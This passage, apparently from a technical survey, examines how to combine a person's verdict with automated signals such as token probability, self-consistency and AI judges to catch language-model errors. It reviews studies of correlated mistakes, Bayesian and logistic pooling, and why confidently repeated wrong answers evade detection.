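The next table shows the share of wrong answers that each rule catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. The scores follow bell curves with unrelated noise. For the two rules that use only verdicts, both judges have the same false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Reader and model confidence | Two judges with AUC 0.751 |
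|---|---|---|
| Better judge alone | 55% | 55% |
| Flag if either objects | 49% | 62% |
| Flag only if both object | 46% | 63% |
| Add the scores equally | 52% | 70% |
| Best weights | 57% | 70% |

When the two judges are equally good, every rule for combining them beats one judge alone, and adding their scores works as well as using the best weights. When a weak reader is combined with a stronger signal, every simple rule does worse than the signal alone. Letting the reader object only in extreme cases could avoid the loss, but in the limit this amounts to ignoring the reader.

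A judge's usefulness as a partner depends on how well its confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones, as well as on its accuracy. Li and Steyvers analyse routing by an AI's confidence. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can be paired with either of two AI systems. The first is right 75% of the time, but its confidence barely separates its right decisions from its wrong ones (a separation of 0.5 standard deviations). The second is right 70% of the time, with a separation of 1.5. By Li and Steyvers's equation, the person would be right about 77% of the time with the first AI and about 81% with the second. The calculation assumes that the person is just as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right, so shared mistakes would lower both figures.

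### Following the more confident judge

Adding two judges' scores with equal weight is closely related to following the more confident judge. Suppose a score above zero means "accept", a score below zero means "flag", and the distance from zero is the judge's confidence. If the judges disagree, the sum has the same sign as the score farther from zero, which is the more confident judge's score.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether pairs of people combine their judgments this way. Participants watched two brief displays and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. They first decided alone, then discussed any disagreement. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which plays the role of d′, and compared the pairs with several models. If two people share only their confidence, the pair's best possible sensitivity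 is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

If the two judges could share the full information behind their judgments, their combined sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), the best possible when their noise is unrelated. The two models give similar results for people of similar skill. But the first model predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member when the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger's is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The ratio for the reader and GPT-3.5's confidence is 0.33, and adding their scores with equal weight gives an AUC of 0.738, below the 0.751 for GPT-3.5's confidence alone. Correlated noise raises the threshold, to about 0.61 at ρ = 0.3.

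In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar skill did better than their better member alone. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one or both members' displays on random trials. Most pairs in which the weaker member's skill was less than 0.4 times the better member's did worse than the better member alone. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, but pairs who could talk did better even if they never learned the right answers.

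*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* found the same pattern in a later experiment on joint decisions through touch. Fourteen pairs with a ratio above 0.4 beat their better members, and five pairs below it did worse. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with a rule of following the more confident person. The rule did as well as discussion when the two people were similarly reliable but worse when they weren't, since people who talk can judge how credible their partner's confidence is. A person who sees a model's confidence score can't judge its credibility without knowing how reliable the score is.

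### When most people are confidently wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, removed the discussion. People answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them and used the more confident member's answer, after adjusting the ratings so that people who are always sure of themselves would not dominate. On the contrast task, this rule was right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair.

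Koriat then asked participants which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. He had chosen some of the pairs to mislead people.

| Items | Better member | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.48% | 85.87% |
| Most people wrong | 26.60% | 19.87% |

On the misleading items, following the less confident person worked better, and that person was right 31.89% of the time. Koriat argues that people are more confident when the clues that come to mind consistently support an answer, and that people draw on much the same clues. Confidence therefore follows the popular answer, which is usually but not always correct. If two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

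In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), real pairs discussed line drawings and geography questions. Discussion made the pattern stronger than it was under the mechanical rule. Pairs improved on items that most people got right and did worse on items that most people got wrong, where they also became more confident in their wrong answers.

Both judges have a negative d′ on such items, because wrong answers score higher than correct ones on average. Adding their scores then makes the result worse. If each judge has a d′ of −0.5 and their noise is unrelated, adding the scores lowers the AUC from 0.36 to 0.31. The same calculation would apply to a reader and a model that share a misconception. Reversing the verdicts would help on these items, but nobody can identify them in advance.

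### When the model's assumptions fail

The combined d′ formula assumes that scores follow bell curves with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, and that ρ is the same for all items. Automated signals often break the bell-curve assumption. A consistency check can give only a limited number of scores, and wrong answers that the model repeats every time all tie at the highest one, so no weighting of that score can separate them.

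The second assumption fails if wrong answers vary more than correct ones, for example because some are absurd and others are convincing. A weighted sum of scores is then no longer the best rule.

The third assumption matters most for shared misses. Suppose that two equal judges face a mix of ordinary errors and plausible ones. Each judge has a d′ of 1.5 on ordinary errors and 0.4 on plausible ones. Their noise is unrelated on correct answers and ordinary errors, but has a correlation of 0.8 on plausible errors. (The numbers are invented.) Adding their scores gives these AUCs:

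| Wrong answers | One judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.933 |
| Plausible | 0.611 | 0.632 |
| Half of each | 0.734 | 0.783 |

In a study that pooled all the errors, adding a second judge would raise the AUC by 0.05. For someone whose questions mostly produce plausible errors, the gain would be only 0.02, and both judges together would still miss many errors.

Pooling also distorts the estimate of ρ, just as mixing easy and hard errors raised the number of shared misses in the earlier example. If both judges score plausible errors one standard deviation higher than ordinary ones, their scores have a correlation of 0.2 across an equal mix of the two, even when they are uncorrelated within each kind. Weights based on that estimate can be wrong for both kinds.

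If ρ is higher among wrong answers than among correct ones, the best rule also changes, because how closely the two scores match becomes evidence. When two judges give an answer almost the same score, relative to their usual scores, the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong, since their noise is more correlated on wrong answers. Equal weighting ignores this evidence, as does any rule that treats agreement between two judges as independent confirmation.

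## Pooling a person's verdict with a model's confidence

An answer that a person and an automated signal both accept is more likely to be correct than one that only the person accepts. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference if we know how often each verdict occurs for correct answers and for wrong ones.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds that an answer is correct are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and 200 are wrong, so the odds are 4 before anyone judges an answer. The person and the signal each accept 90% of the correct answers. The person also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so the person's acceptance is 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25 times as common for correct answers as for wrong answers. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

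4 × 2.25 = 9

Odds of 9 mean that one in ten of the answers the person accepts is wrong. The signal accepts 90% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.35 = 2.57. If the person's and the signal's mistakes are unrelated, we can multiply the odds by this ratio, which raises them to about 23. In that case, 4.1% of the answers that both accept are wrong.

In the example, however, the signal accepts 50 of the 80 wrong answers that the person accepted, or 62.5%. Once the person has accepted an answer, the signal's acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.625 = 1.44. This raises the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 13, so 7.2% of the answers that both accept are wrong.

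| Verdicts | Share wrong if misses are unrelated | Share wrong with 50 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Person accepts, signal flags | 42% | 29% |
| Person flags, signal accepts | 37% | 22% |
| Both flag | 91% | 93% |

Someone who accepts every answer that is more likely correct than wrong would reach the same verdicts from either column. Ignoring the dependence doesn't reduce accuracy here, but it understates the error rate among accepted answers. A user who wants that rate below 5% would wrongly think that two acceptances are enough.

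Dependence between two detectors matters more when what they are detecting is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83.1%. If half of the AI's false flags fell on patients whom the doctor had also wrongly flagged, the chance after two flags would be only about 9%. The same arithmetic applies to detecting the errors of a model that is rarely wrong.

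Bayes' rule handles graded scores in the same way, with a likelihood ratio for each possible score. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of this ratio is the judge's d′ times the score, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Because multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms, doing so for two unrelated judges then gives the same result as the best weighted sum of their scores.

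### Pooling a label with a calibrated probability

People usually give a verdict without a probability, while a model can give a probability for every option. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) pool the two for image classification. If the person chooses label i, the pooled probability of label j is

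p(j) = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k

where φ_ij is the chance that the person says i when the truth is j, and m_j is the model's calibrated probability for j. The table of all the φ values is called a confusion matrix. In one of their examples, a person labels a noisy picture of a bear as a dog. The network gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration lowers to 0.78, and after pooling it is 0.74. The person's mistake barely moves the result.

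For accept-or-flag verdicts, the formula gives the thresholds at which the model's confidence overrules the person. In the example of 1,000 answers, the person's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.60, or one sixth, so the pooled verdict on a flagged answer is "accept" only if the model's calibrated probability of being correct is above 6/7, or 0.86. If the person accepts the answer, the pooled verdict is "flag" only if that probability is below 0.31. The original odds of 4 don't enter the calculation separately, because a calibrated probability already reflects how often the model is right.

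This rule can accept a wrong answer that the person has flagged. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a calibrated probability of 0.95, which is odds of 19, and the person flags it. The flag divides the odds by 6, leaving 3.2, so the system accepts the answer with 76% confidence. If the person's and the model's mistakes were unrelated, most answers with this confidence and a flag would be correct, but the system would still accept the wrong ones.

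Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs. On the first, the person was wrong on 4.62% of images and the network on 6.10%, while the pooled verdict was wrong on 2.85%. On the second, which used distorted images, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. A version that used the network's label without its probabilities did much worse. It failed to beat the more accurate of the two on the first set, and needed many labelled images to do so on the second.

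Calibration matters because pooling uses the size of the model's probabilities as well as their order. The researchers made one network more or less confident without changing any of its labels. Overconfidence moved the pooled error rate towards the network's, and underconfidence moved it towards the person's. They corrected the confidence with a single adjustable number, and ten labelled images were enough to fit the method.

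Ten images are too few to show how two judges' mistakes overlap, though, and the method assumes that the mistakes are unrelated for any given true label. Kerrigan and colleagues found fairly weak dependence in their two datasets. They also cite earlier work showing that the assumption can lead to the best verdicts even when it is false, as in the table above. When they replaced the person with a second network, pooling often failed to beat the better network, and they suspect the two networks were too alike.

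### Estimating how two judges vary together

Steyvers and colleagues (2022) estimate from data how correlated a person's mistakes are with a network's, instead of assuming they are unrelated. They model how a person and a network might choose among 16 possible labels for an image.

1. For each label, the person and the network each have a hidden score for how well it fits the image. The two scores come as a pair from a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, and their averages are higher for the true label than for the others.
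2. The network's scores, converted to probabilities, are its output.
3. The person's scores stay hidden. The person usually picks the label with the highest score, with some randomness.
4. The person rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The rating depends on where the score of the chosen label falls between cut-offs, again with some randomness.

A simulation uses images with known labels to find the values of ρ and the other quantities that best explain the recorded choices, ratings and probabilities. The fitted model can then calculate the probability of each label for a new image. The method uses people's rough confidence ratings, so they don't have to give 16 probabilities.

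The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, which gave 4,800 images. A group of 145 people made 28,997 classifications, at least six per image. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images after varying amounts of extra training on distorted images.

On the least distorted images, with one round of extra training, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The photograph study by Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast, but it correlated right and wrong verdicts rather than hidden scores, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

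### A strict test of success

Steyvers and colleagues ask more of a mixed pair than that it beat its better member. They compare the accuracy of one person and one network (HM) with the accuracy of two people (HH) and of two different networks (MM). The mixed pair succeeds only if

A_HM > max(A_HH, A_MM)

This is a sensible test for someone choosing a second judge, because a second person or a second network would usually help too.

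They show that each pair's accuracy depends on a single number, r, which rises with the pair's combined skill. For a mixed pair,

r_HM = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)] / σ

a_H and a_M are the average scores that the person and the network give the true label when false labels average zero, and σ is the spread of the scores. If d_H = a_H / σ and d_M = a_M / σ, squaring both sides gives the combined d′ formula from the previous section. For two judges of the same kind, the formula becomes d√(2 / (1 + ρ)), the earlier result for equal judges. With only two labels, the pair's accuracy is Φ(r / √2), the same conversion that turns d′ into an AUC.

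With correlations of 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for each same-kind pair, the formula predicts that the mixed pair wins only if the weaker judge's d′ is at least about 79% of the stronger judge's. If the person's and the network's noise were uncorrelated, 42% would be enough. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs won only within a fairly narrow range of skill differences. A person paired with AlexNet, one of the networks, did not always beat two people.

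Within that band, a weaker judge of a different kind can add more than a second judge of the same kind. People who read a chatbot's answer without looking anything up will find that condition hard to meet. The readers of GPT-3.5's answers had only a third of the d′ of the model's own confidence. Even if their noise were unrelated to the model's, they would add less than a second automated signal that was as good as the first and had a correlation of 0.7 with it.

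The researchers also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. One part corrected for a judge's mistakes on particular labels. The table gives the accuracy of person-network pairs, averaged over the five networks.

| What the pooling used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges' confidence and label corrections | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the person's confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
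| Same, without the network's confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Only the two chosen labels | 89.5% | 63.6% |

Leaving out the network's confidence hurt performance more than leaving out the person's. The network gave a probability for each of the 16 labels, while the person gave one rating on a three-point scale. But that rating is easy to ask for, and it helped about as much as correcting for mistakes on particular labels.

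These results concern photographs and networks designed between 2012 and 2017, so the correlation of 0.4 may not hold for a reader and a language model. The people also classified each image without first seeing the network's choice, which differs from checking an answer. The statistical model uses one correlation, ρ, for true and false labels, so it can't show whether two judges are more strongly correlated when a label is wrong, and the correlation on wrong labels determines shared misses.

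Kelly et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, use a related model to decide whether asking another expert is worth the cost. They report that on two medical tasks and two sets of photographs, it substantially reduced the cost of consulting experts while keeping accuracy high.

### Fitting the weights directly

A simpler approach skips the hidden scores. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers. For a choice between two options, they calculate

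log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

The size of x_H is the person's confidence, and its sign is positive if the person chose the first option and negative otherwise. The machine's x_M is defined the same way. The method learns the β weights from items with known answers, and each extra judge adds a term.

Like Bayes' rule, this method adds evidence on the log-odds scale, but it fits the weights together, so a judge who mostly repeats the other gets a smaller weight. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the fitted weights approach the best weights described earlier and already account for the correlation, so a consistent correlation needs no separate estimate.

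Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on BrainBench, a benchmark in which the task is to identify the real result of a neuroscience study. Each of the 100 cases pairs a published abstract with a version whose findings GPT-4 had changed. The 171 participating neuroscientists made 503 usable judgements and rated their confidence on a slider. They were right about 70% of the time overall, 63.2% when their confidence was in the lowest third of the scale and 81.9% when it was in the highest third.

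Three versions of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, took the same test. Each chose the abstract with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are under the model, and the difference in perplexity between the two served as its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts on average, but the cases that were hard for one model were more similar to those that were hard for another model than to those that were hard for the experts.

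Adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and used only the choices, teams with a person were no longer reliably better. But on the distorted photographs, removing confidence made no difference to teams with a person. So the gain doesn't always come from confidence ratings, and a study can check whether it does by leaving them out.

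The logistic method was also more accurate than the Bayesian model on the three pairs of an expert and a language model. It took seconds to run, while the Bayesian model took 12 to 13 days. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian model lost information because they had to round people's confidence to three levels.

This study comes closest of these to pooling a reader's judgement with token probability, but the signal came from a model that hadn't written the text. A model that writes a false finding itself has already given that wording a fairly high probability. The researchers also chose models that were only moderately better than the experts, because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly better model. Language models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, so adding an expert could help much less today. The reported significance is probably too strong as well, since the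 tests seem to treat teams as separate data points even though they share members and cases.

### What two calibrated probabilities leave out

All these methods either assume how the two judges' mistakes are related or learn it from data. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove from four premises that some such assumption or learning is unavoidable.

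1. Every answer is either correct or wrong, and the goal is to classify as many answers correctly as possible.
2. Each judge gives a calibrated probability that the answer is correct.
3. A fixed rule without randomness turns the probabilities into a verdict, and it uses no other information.
4. The rule must be reliable, meaning that it is at least as accurate as the less accurate judge in every situation that fits the first two premises.

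A rule that never does worse than the weaker judge must always follow the same judge, except possibly when another judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident judge both break this condition, so each sometimes does worse than the weaker judge.

A small example built by the method of their proof shows how averaging can fail. Two judges assess 17 answers:

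| Answers | Truth | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 12 | Correct | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both judges are calibrated. Judge A gives 0.4 to five answers, two of which are correct, and Judge B gives 0.8 to fifteen, twelve of which are correct. Judge A is right on 15 of the 17 answers. Judge B accepts all 17 and is right on 14, and averaging the two judges' scores also gets 14 right.

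If we add 17 more answers with the judges' roles swapped, each judge is right on 29 of the 34 answers, but their average is right on only 28. Following the more confident judge gives the same verdicts as averaging.

The general proof works the same way for any rule that doesn't always follow one judge. Peng and colleagues find a pair of probabilities at which the rule contradicts one judge, and assign that pair to a group of answers on which the rule's verdict is wrong. They then add other answers to keep each judge calibrated. Doing this for each judge and combining the results gives a case where the rule is less accurate than both.

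### Why data on both judges removes the problem

In the 34-answer example, every answer that received 0.4 from one judge and 0.8 from the other was wrong. Anyone with a record of both judges' probabilities and the true answers would notice this, flag such answers, and be right on all 34. The pattern isn't visible in either judge's calibration, because calibration describes one judge at a time.

The example of 1,000 answers has the same gap. An answer has a 90% chance of being correct if the person accepts it and a 40% chance if the person flags it. For the signal, the figures are 91% and 38%. Averaging these probabilities means flagging an answer only when both the person and the signal flag it. If they share 50 misses and their false alarms are unrelated, this rule is right on 892 answers, compared with 840 for the person alone and 850 for the signal alone.

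But the same four percentages also fit a case in which the judges never miss the same error and always wrongly flag the same correct answers. They would both flag only 50 of the wrong answers, and the averaging rule would be right on 770 answers. Flagging an answer when either judge objects would be better, because it would be right on 920. In the original example, that rule would be right on 798.

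The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Steyvers and colleagues and Yáñez and colleagues report, since both groups fitted their methods to items that people and machines had both judged. Kerrigan and colleagues instead assume that people's and machines' mistakes are unrelated, and their method isn't justified if that assumption is badly wrong. Weights fitted to joint data reflect only the patterns in that data, so they may be wrong if users start asking questions on which the two sets of mistakes overlap differently.

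The theorem shows that no useful simple rule is safe in every situation, but it doesn't show how often such a rule will fail. It applies only when there are two possible labels and performance is measured by counting correct verdicts. Peng and colleagues note that if the goal is instead a probability with a small squared error, the average of the judges' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate judge.

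The exception for certainty suggests a cautious way to divide the work, in which one judge normally decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes, such as an answer of 60 to the question of how many US states have a coastline. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is always right, so overruling can't hurt. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the judge may be right far less than 95% of the time on the answers where the two disagree. In practice, people are sometimes certain and wrong, so even this rule can introduce errors.

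### When people count the same evidence twice

Someone who sees a signal's verdict next to an answer has to combine it mentally with their own judgement. In the 1,000-answer example, an answer that the person accepts has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the signal accepts it too and the person treats this as independent confirmation, their estimate falls to 4.1%, although the true figure is 7.2%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses this error, which is called correlation neglect.

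The paper models a person and an AI who estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of cues, which are separate, equally noisy pieces of evidence. Each averages the cues they have. The overlap λ (lambda) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. For example, if a chatbot learned a date from a web page and the user checks it on the same page, that page is a shared cue.

Suppose that the person has 8 cues and that background knowledge is worth another 8. The AI reports the average of 4 cues. The table shows the person's expected squared error with the AI's advice, as a percentage of the error without it. (The inputs are invented, and the results follow from the paper's formulas.)

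| AI's cues the person already has | Advice weighted correctly | Advice treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 of 4 | 98% | 104% |

Correlation neglect, or treating the person's and the model's errors as independent, does almost no harm when those errors overlap little. When they overlap heavily, it makes the person less accurate than they would be without the model's advice, even though that advice could have helped slightly.

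The turning point is an overlap of one half. Below it, advice always helps a person who neglects the correlation, however weak the AI is. Above it, the AI must have more cues than

(background knowledge + person's cues) × (2λ − 1)

before its advice helps. At an overlap of 0.75, that is 16 × 0.5 = 8 cues. But an AI with 8 cues is already as accurate by itself as this person is, and any stronger AI does better alone than the person does with its advice. The assisted person is therefore never the best choice in this example.

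A person who knew the overlap and weighted the advice correctly would never do worse by seeing it, and would always do at least as well as the AI alone. So in this model, the harm comes entirely from how people use the advice.

An AI can improve without overlapping less with the person. If it improves by collecting more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays about the same. The overlap would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of source, or if people began looking at different evidence. The paper therefore suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss.

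The model is purely theoretical and covers only one kind of dependence, in which judges share evidence about the truth but not irrelevant influences, such as a tendency to believe smooth writing. As a result, ρ can't exceed the ratio of the weaker judge's skill to the stronger's, and the second gain described in the previous section can't occur. As evidence that people neglect correlation, the paper cites earlier experiments, including work by Enke and Zimmermann on how people combine information from several sources.

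The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues fits this account, because raters who saw the AI judge's evidence, reasoning and verdict adopted more of its mistakes. But they may simply have trusted a well-written argument, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A program that pools the verdicts with weights fitted to joint data avoids double counting, provided the conditions match those in the data. Weights fitted to data from people who judged alone no longer apply once users can see the signal, because it has then already influenced their verdicts.

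## Wrong answers that automated signals rate as confident

Every way of combining a person with an automated signal depends on the signal scoring most wrong answers lower than correct ones. A confident error is a wrong answer that gets a score typical of correct answers. It can look confident because the model gave its words a high probability, or because the model repeats the same wrong answer every time someone asks.

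### High probability and repetition

Chauhan sorts errors by these two properties in a classification named DECK after the initials of its four types. The examples in the table are answers to a question about an obscure botanist's occupation.

| Type | Token probability | Repeated samples | Example | Signals that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | High | Differ | "Painter", "lawyer" and "priest", each rated almost certainly true | Consistency, AI judge |
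| Entrenched | High | Agree | "Politician" every time, with high probability | AI judge, if it doesn't share the mistake |
| Confabulation | Low | Differ | "Painter", "lawyer" and "priest", each with low probability | All three |
| Knotted | Low | Agree | "Politician" every time, with low probability | Token probability, AI judge |

The botanist and the varying answers are invented, but the answer "politician" comes from Chauhan's experiments. When asked the occupations of little-known people, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes settled on the most common answer to that kind of question and repeated it confidently. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model from Meta, repeated such answers with lower probability.

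Drift and Knotted errors are possible because the probability a model gives an answer can differ from how often its samples agree, even though an answer with a probability of 0.9 should appear in about nine in ten samples. One cause is the phrasing problem, in which a model splits its probability among ten wordings of "politician" although its samples all agree. Another is that Chauhan's "token probability" is often P(True), which was the best signal of this family in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. A model can give three different answers and rate each of them as true.

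In Chauhan's worked example, Llama-3-8B answered 205 of 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA incorrectly. The consistency signal missed 63 of these errors and P(True) missed 58. Both missed 35 (17%), which are the Entrenched errors. The consistency signal alone missed 28 (Knotted), P(True) alone missed 23 (Drift), and both signals caught the other 119 (Confabulation).

The two signals missed 35 of the same errors, compared with about 18 if their misses were unrelated. The correlation between their misses is 0.40, so the second signal catches fewer additional errors than its own miss rate suggests. The threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was a P(True) of 0.996, so an answer that the model rated 99% likely to be true counted as doubtful.

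### How well the best signals do

Chauhan tested 15 signals on three models and four sets of 500 questions each. The table shows the range of AUCs for the best consistency signal, the best token-probability signal and the best AI judge.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
| HaluEval (questions chosen to provoke errors) | 0.64–0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
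| PopQA (facts about famous and obscure subjects) | 0.67–0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.69–0.79 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.50–0.53 |

These figures are slightly too high, because Chauhan picked the best signal in each family using the same answers that produced the AUCs.

On TriviaQA, the signals were much better at finding Llama-3-8B's errors than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o made only 98 errors on the same 500 questions. A stronger model may no longer make the errors it would have been unsure about, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be confident. But on PopQA, where many questions are about things that few web pages mention, the signals did better on GPT-4o than on Llama-3-8B, so a stronger model's errors aren't always harder to detect. It seems to matter whether the model is wrong because it has little information or because it has learned something false.

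To check the classification, Chauhan predicted that answers about rare subjects would most often be Confabulation and answers about popular subjects would most often be Entrenched. The predictions mostly held, but the test included correct answers. A correct answer about a famous person will usually have high probability and repeat across samples, so it falls in the same group as an Entrenched error. The result for popular subjects is therefore weak evidence about errors, and for two of the three models it did not differ reliably from the result for ordinary subjects.

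### Questions that have no answer

All three families of signal performed close to chance on SelfAware, whose questions have no knowable answer. An answer counted as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "there is no definitive answer". By this standard, 88% to 93% of responses were wrong. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 signals had an AUC below 0.5, and the AUC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on SelfAware.

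An AUC of 0.331 means that P(True) usually rated the wrong answers above the right ones. The right response to these questions is to admit uncertainty, but P(True) measures confidence, which is naturally lower for "I don't know" than for a fluent guess. Chauhan proposes detecting unanswerable questions and refusing them before any signal scores the answer. Every weighted combination of the signals had an AUC between 0.41 and 0.61.

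Chauhan attributes the failure to models that repeat the same confident fabrication. The evidence for this is good for Llama-3-8B, where 62% of responses were Entrenched, but poor for the other two models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen consistency signal counted word-for-word matches and gave every response a score of 0. The threshold then classified all 500 responses as "consistent", so whether they counted as Entrenched depended only on token probability. The AUCs are also imprecise because there were only 47 correct responses for GPT-4o and 60 for Gemini.

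Chauhan also trained a linear probe on Llama-3-8B's activations, using TriviaQA answers marked right or wrong. At the model's last layer, the probe reached an AUC of 0.74 on other TriviaQA answers but 0.43 on the unanswerable questions. Probes at earlier layers reached AUCs on the unanswerable questions of 0.63 at layer 8 of 32, 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.61 at layer 24. After a correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result was distinguishable from chance, and the lower end of its interval was 0.51. The model's activations may therefore contain some information about these errors, but the layer 8 probe is too weak to be a useful detector.

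### Errors that larger models keep repeating

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined repetition on its own in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected a model's most likely answer to a question and 15 further samples, and called the answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 responses had the same meaning.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, on both TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Other errors became much rarer, so repeated errors make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

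The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers more likely than the temperature of 1 in Chauhan's experiments. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one of two one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The chance that 15 samples all give the more likely answer is about 4%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, which raises that chance to 40%. Some of the repeated errors might therefore have been rated as doubtful at a higher temperature.

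To compare signals, the researchers built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, alongside correct ones. One set included only repeated errors as its wrong answers, and the other included only the remaining errors. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets.

| Signal | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
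| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The test's design almost guarantees that semantic entropy fails, because the test includes only errors on which the samples agreed, and semantic entropy can only react to samples that disagree. The other rows are more informative, because a repeated error need not, by definition, have a high P(True) or be classified as correct by a probe. Every signal got worse, but probes kept more of their ability than the rest.

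### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. To find such errors, Simhi and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked each question again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and counted the wrong answers whose certainty was above the threshold described earlier.

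Between 2% and 20% of the answers became wrong after the new introduction, depending on the model, the introduction and the question set. Of those errors, 10% to 40% were above the certainty threshold. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 691 of 19,607 answers became wrong, and about a fifth of these were above the threshold, or about 0.7% of all answers. The researchers had discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been acceptable, so their count may be too low.

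Instruction-tuned models made more of their errors with high certainty. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the tuned version. The errors of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had the same certainty as those of the 9-billion version, or slightly higher.

The confident errors also partly overlapped between introductions. The researchers compared the child's request with a story about two students taking a test. Confident errors that occurred with both introductions made up 7% to 36% of those that occurred with either, compared with 2% to 13% for randomly chosen errors. So the confident errors aren't just random, although most still depended on the introduction. Asking the question again without an introduction could catch many of them, since the model answered that version correctly all six times.

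In one published example, the tuned Llama model was asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. It answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and almost no semantic entropy. The correct answer is hydrogen chloride, which the model gave when asked the question alone.

At least two of the six published examples are arguably not errors. One question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Another asks for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the model's "species richness" is a better answer than the reference, "biodiversity".

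Mistakes in the answer key affect every study of confident errors. A correct answer that the key marks as wrong will usually have high token probability and repeat across samples, so it looks like an Entrenched error. These mistakes don't become rarer as models improve, so they could partly explain why repeated errors persist in larger models and why signals seem to do worse on stronger ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest other causes, such as common misconceptions in the training text, and leave the question open.

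### Errors from strong associations

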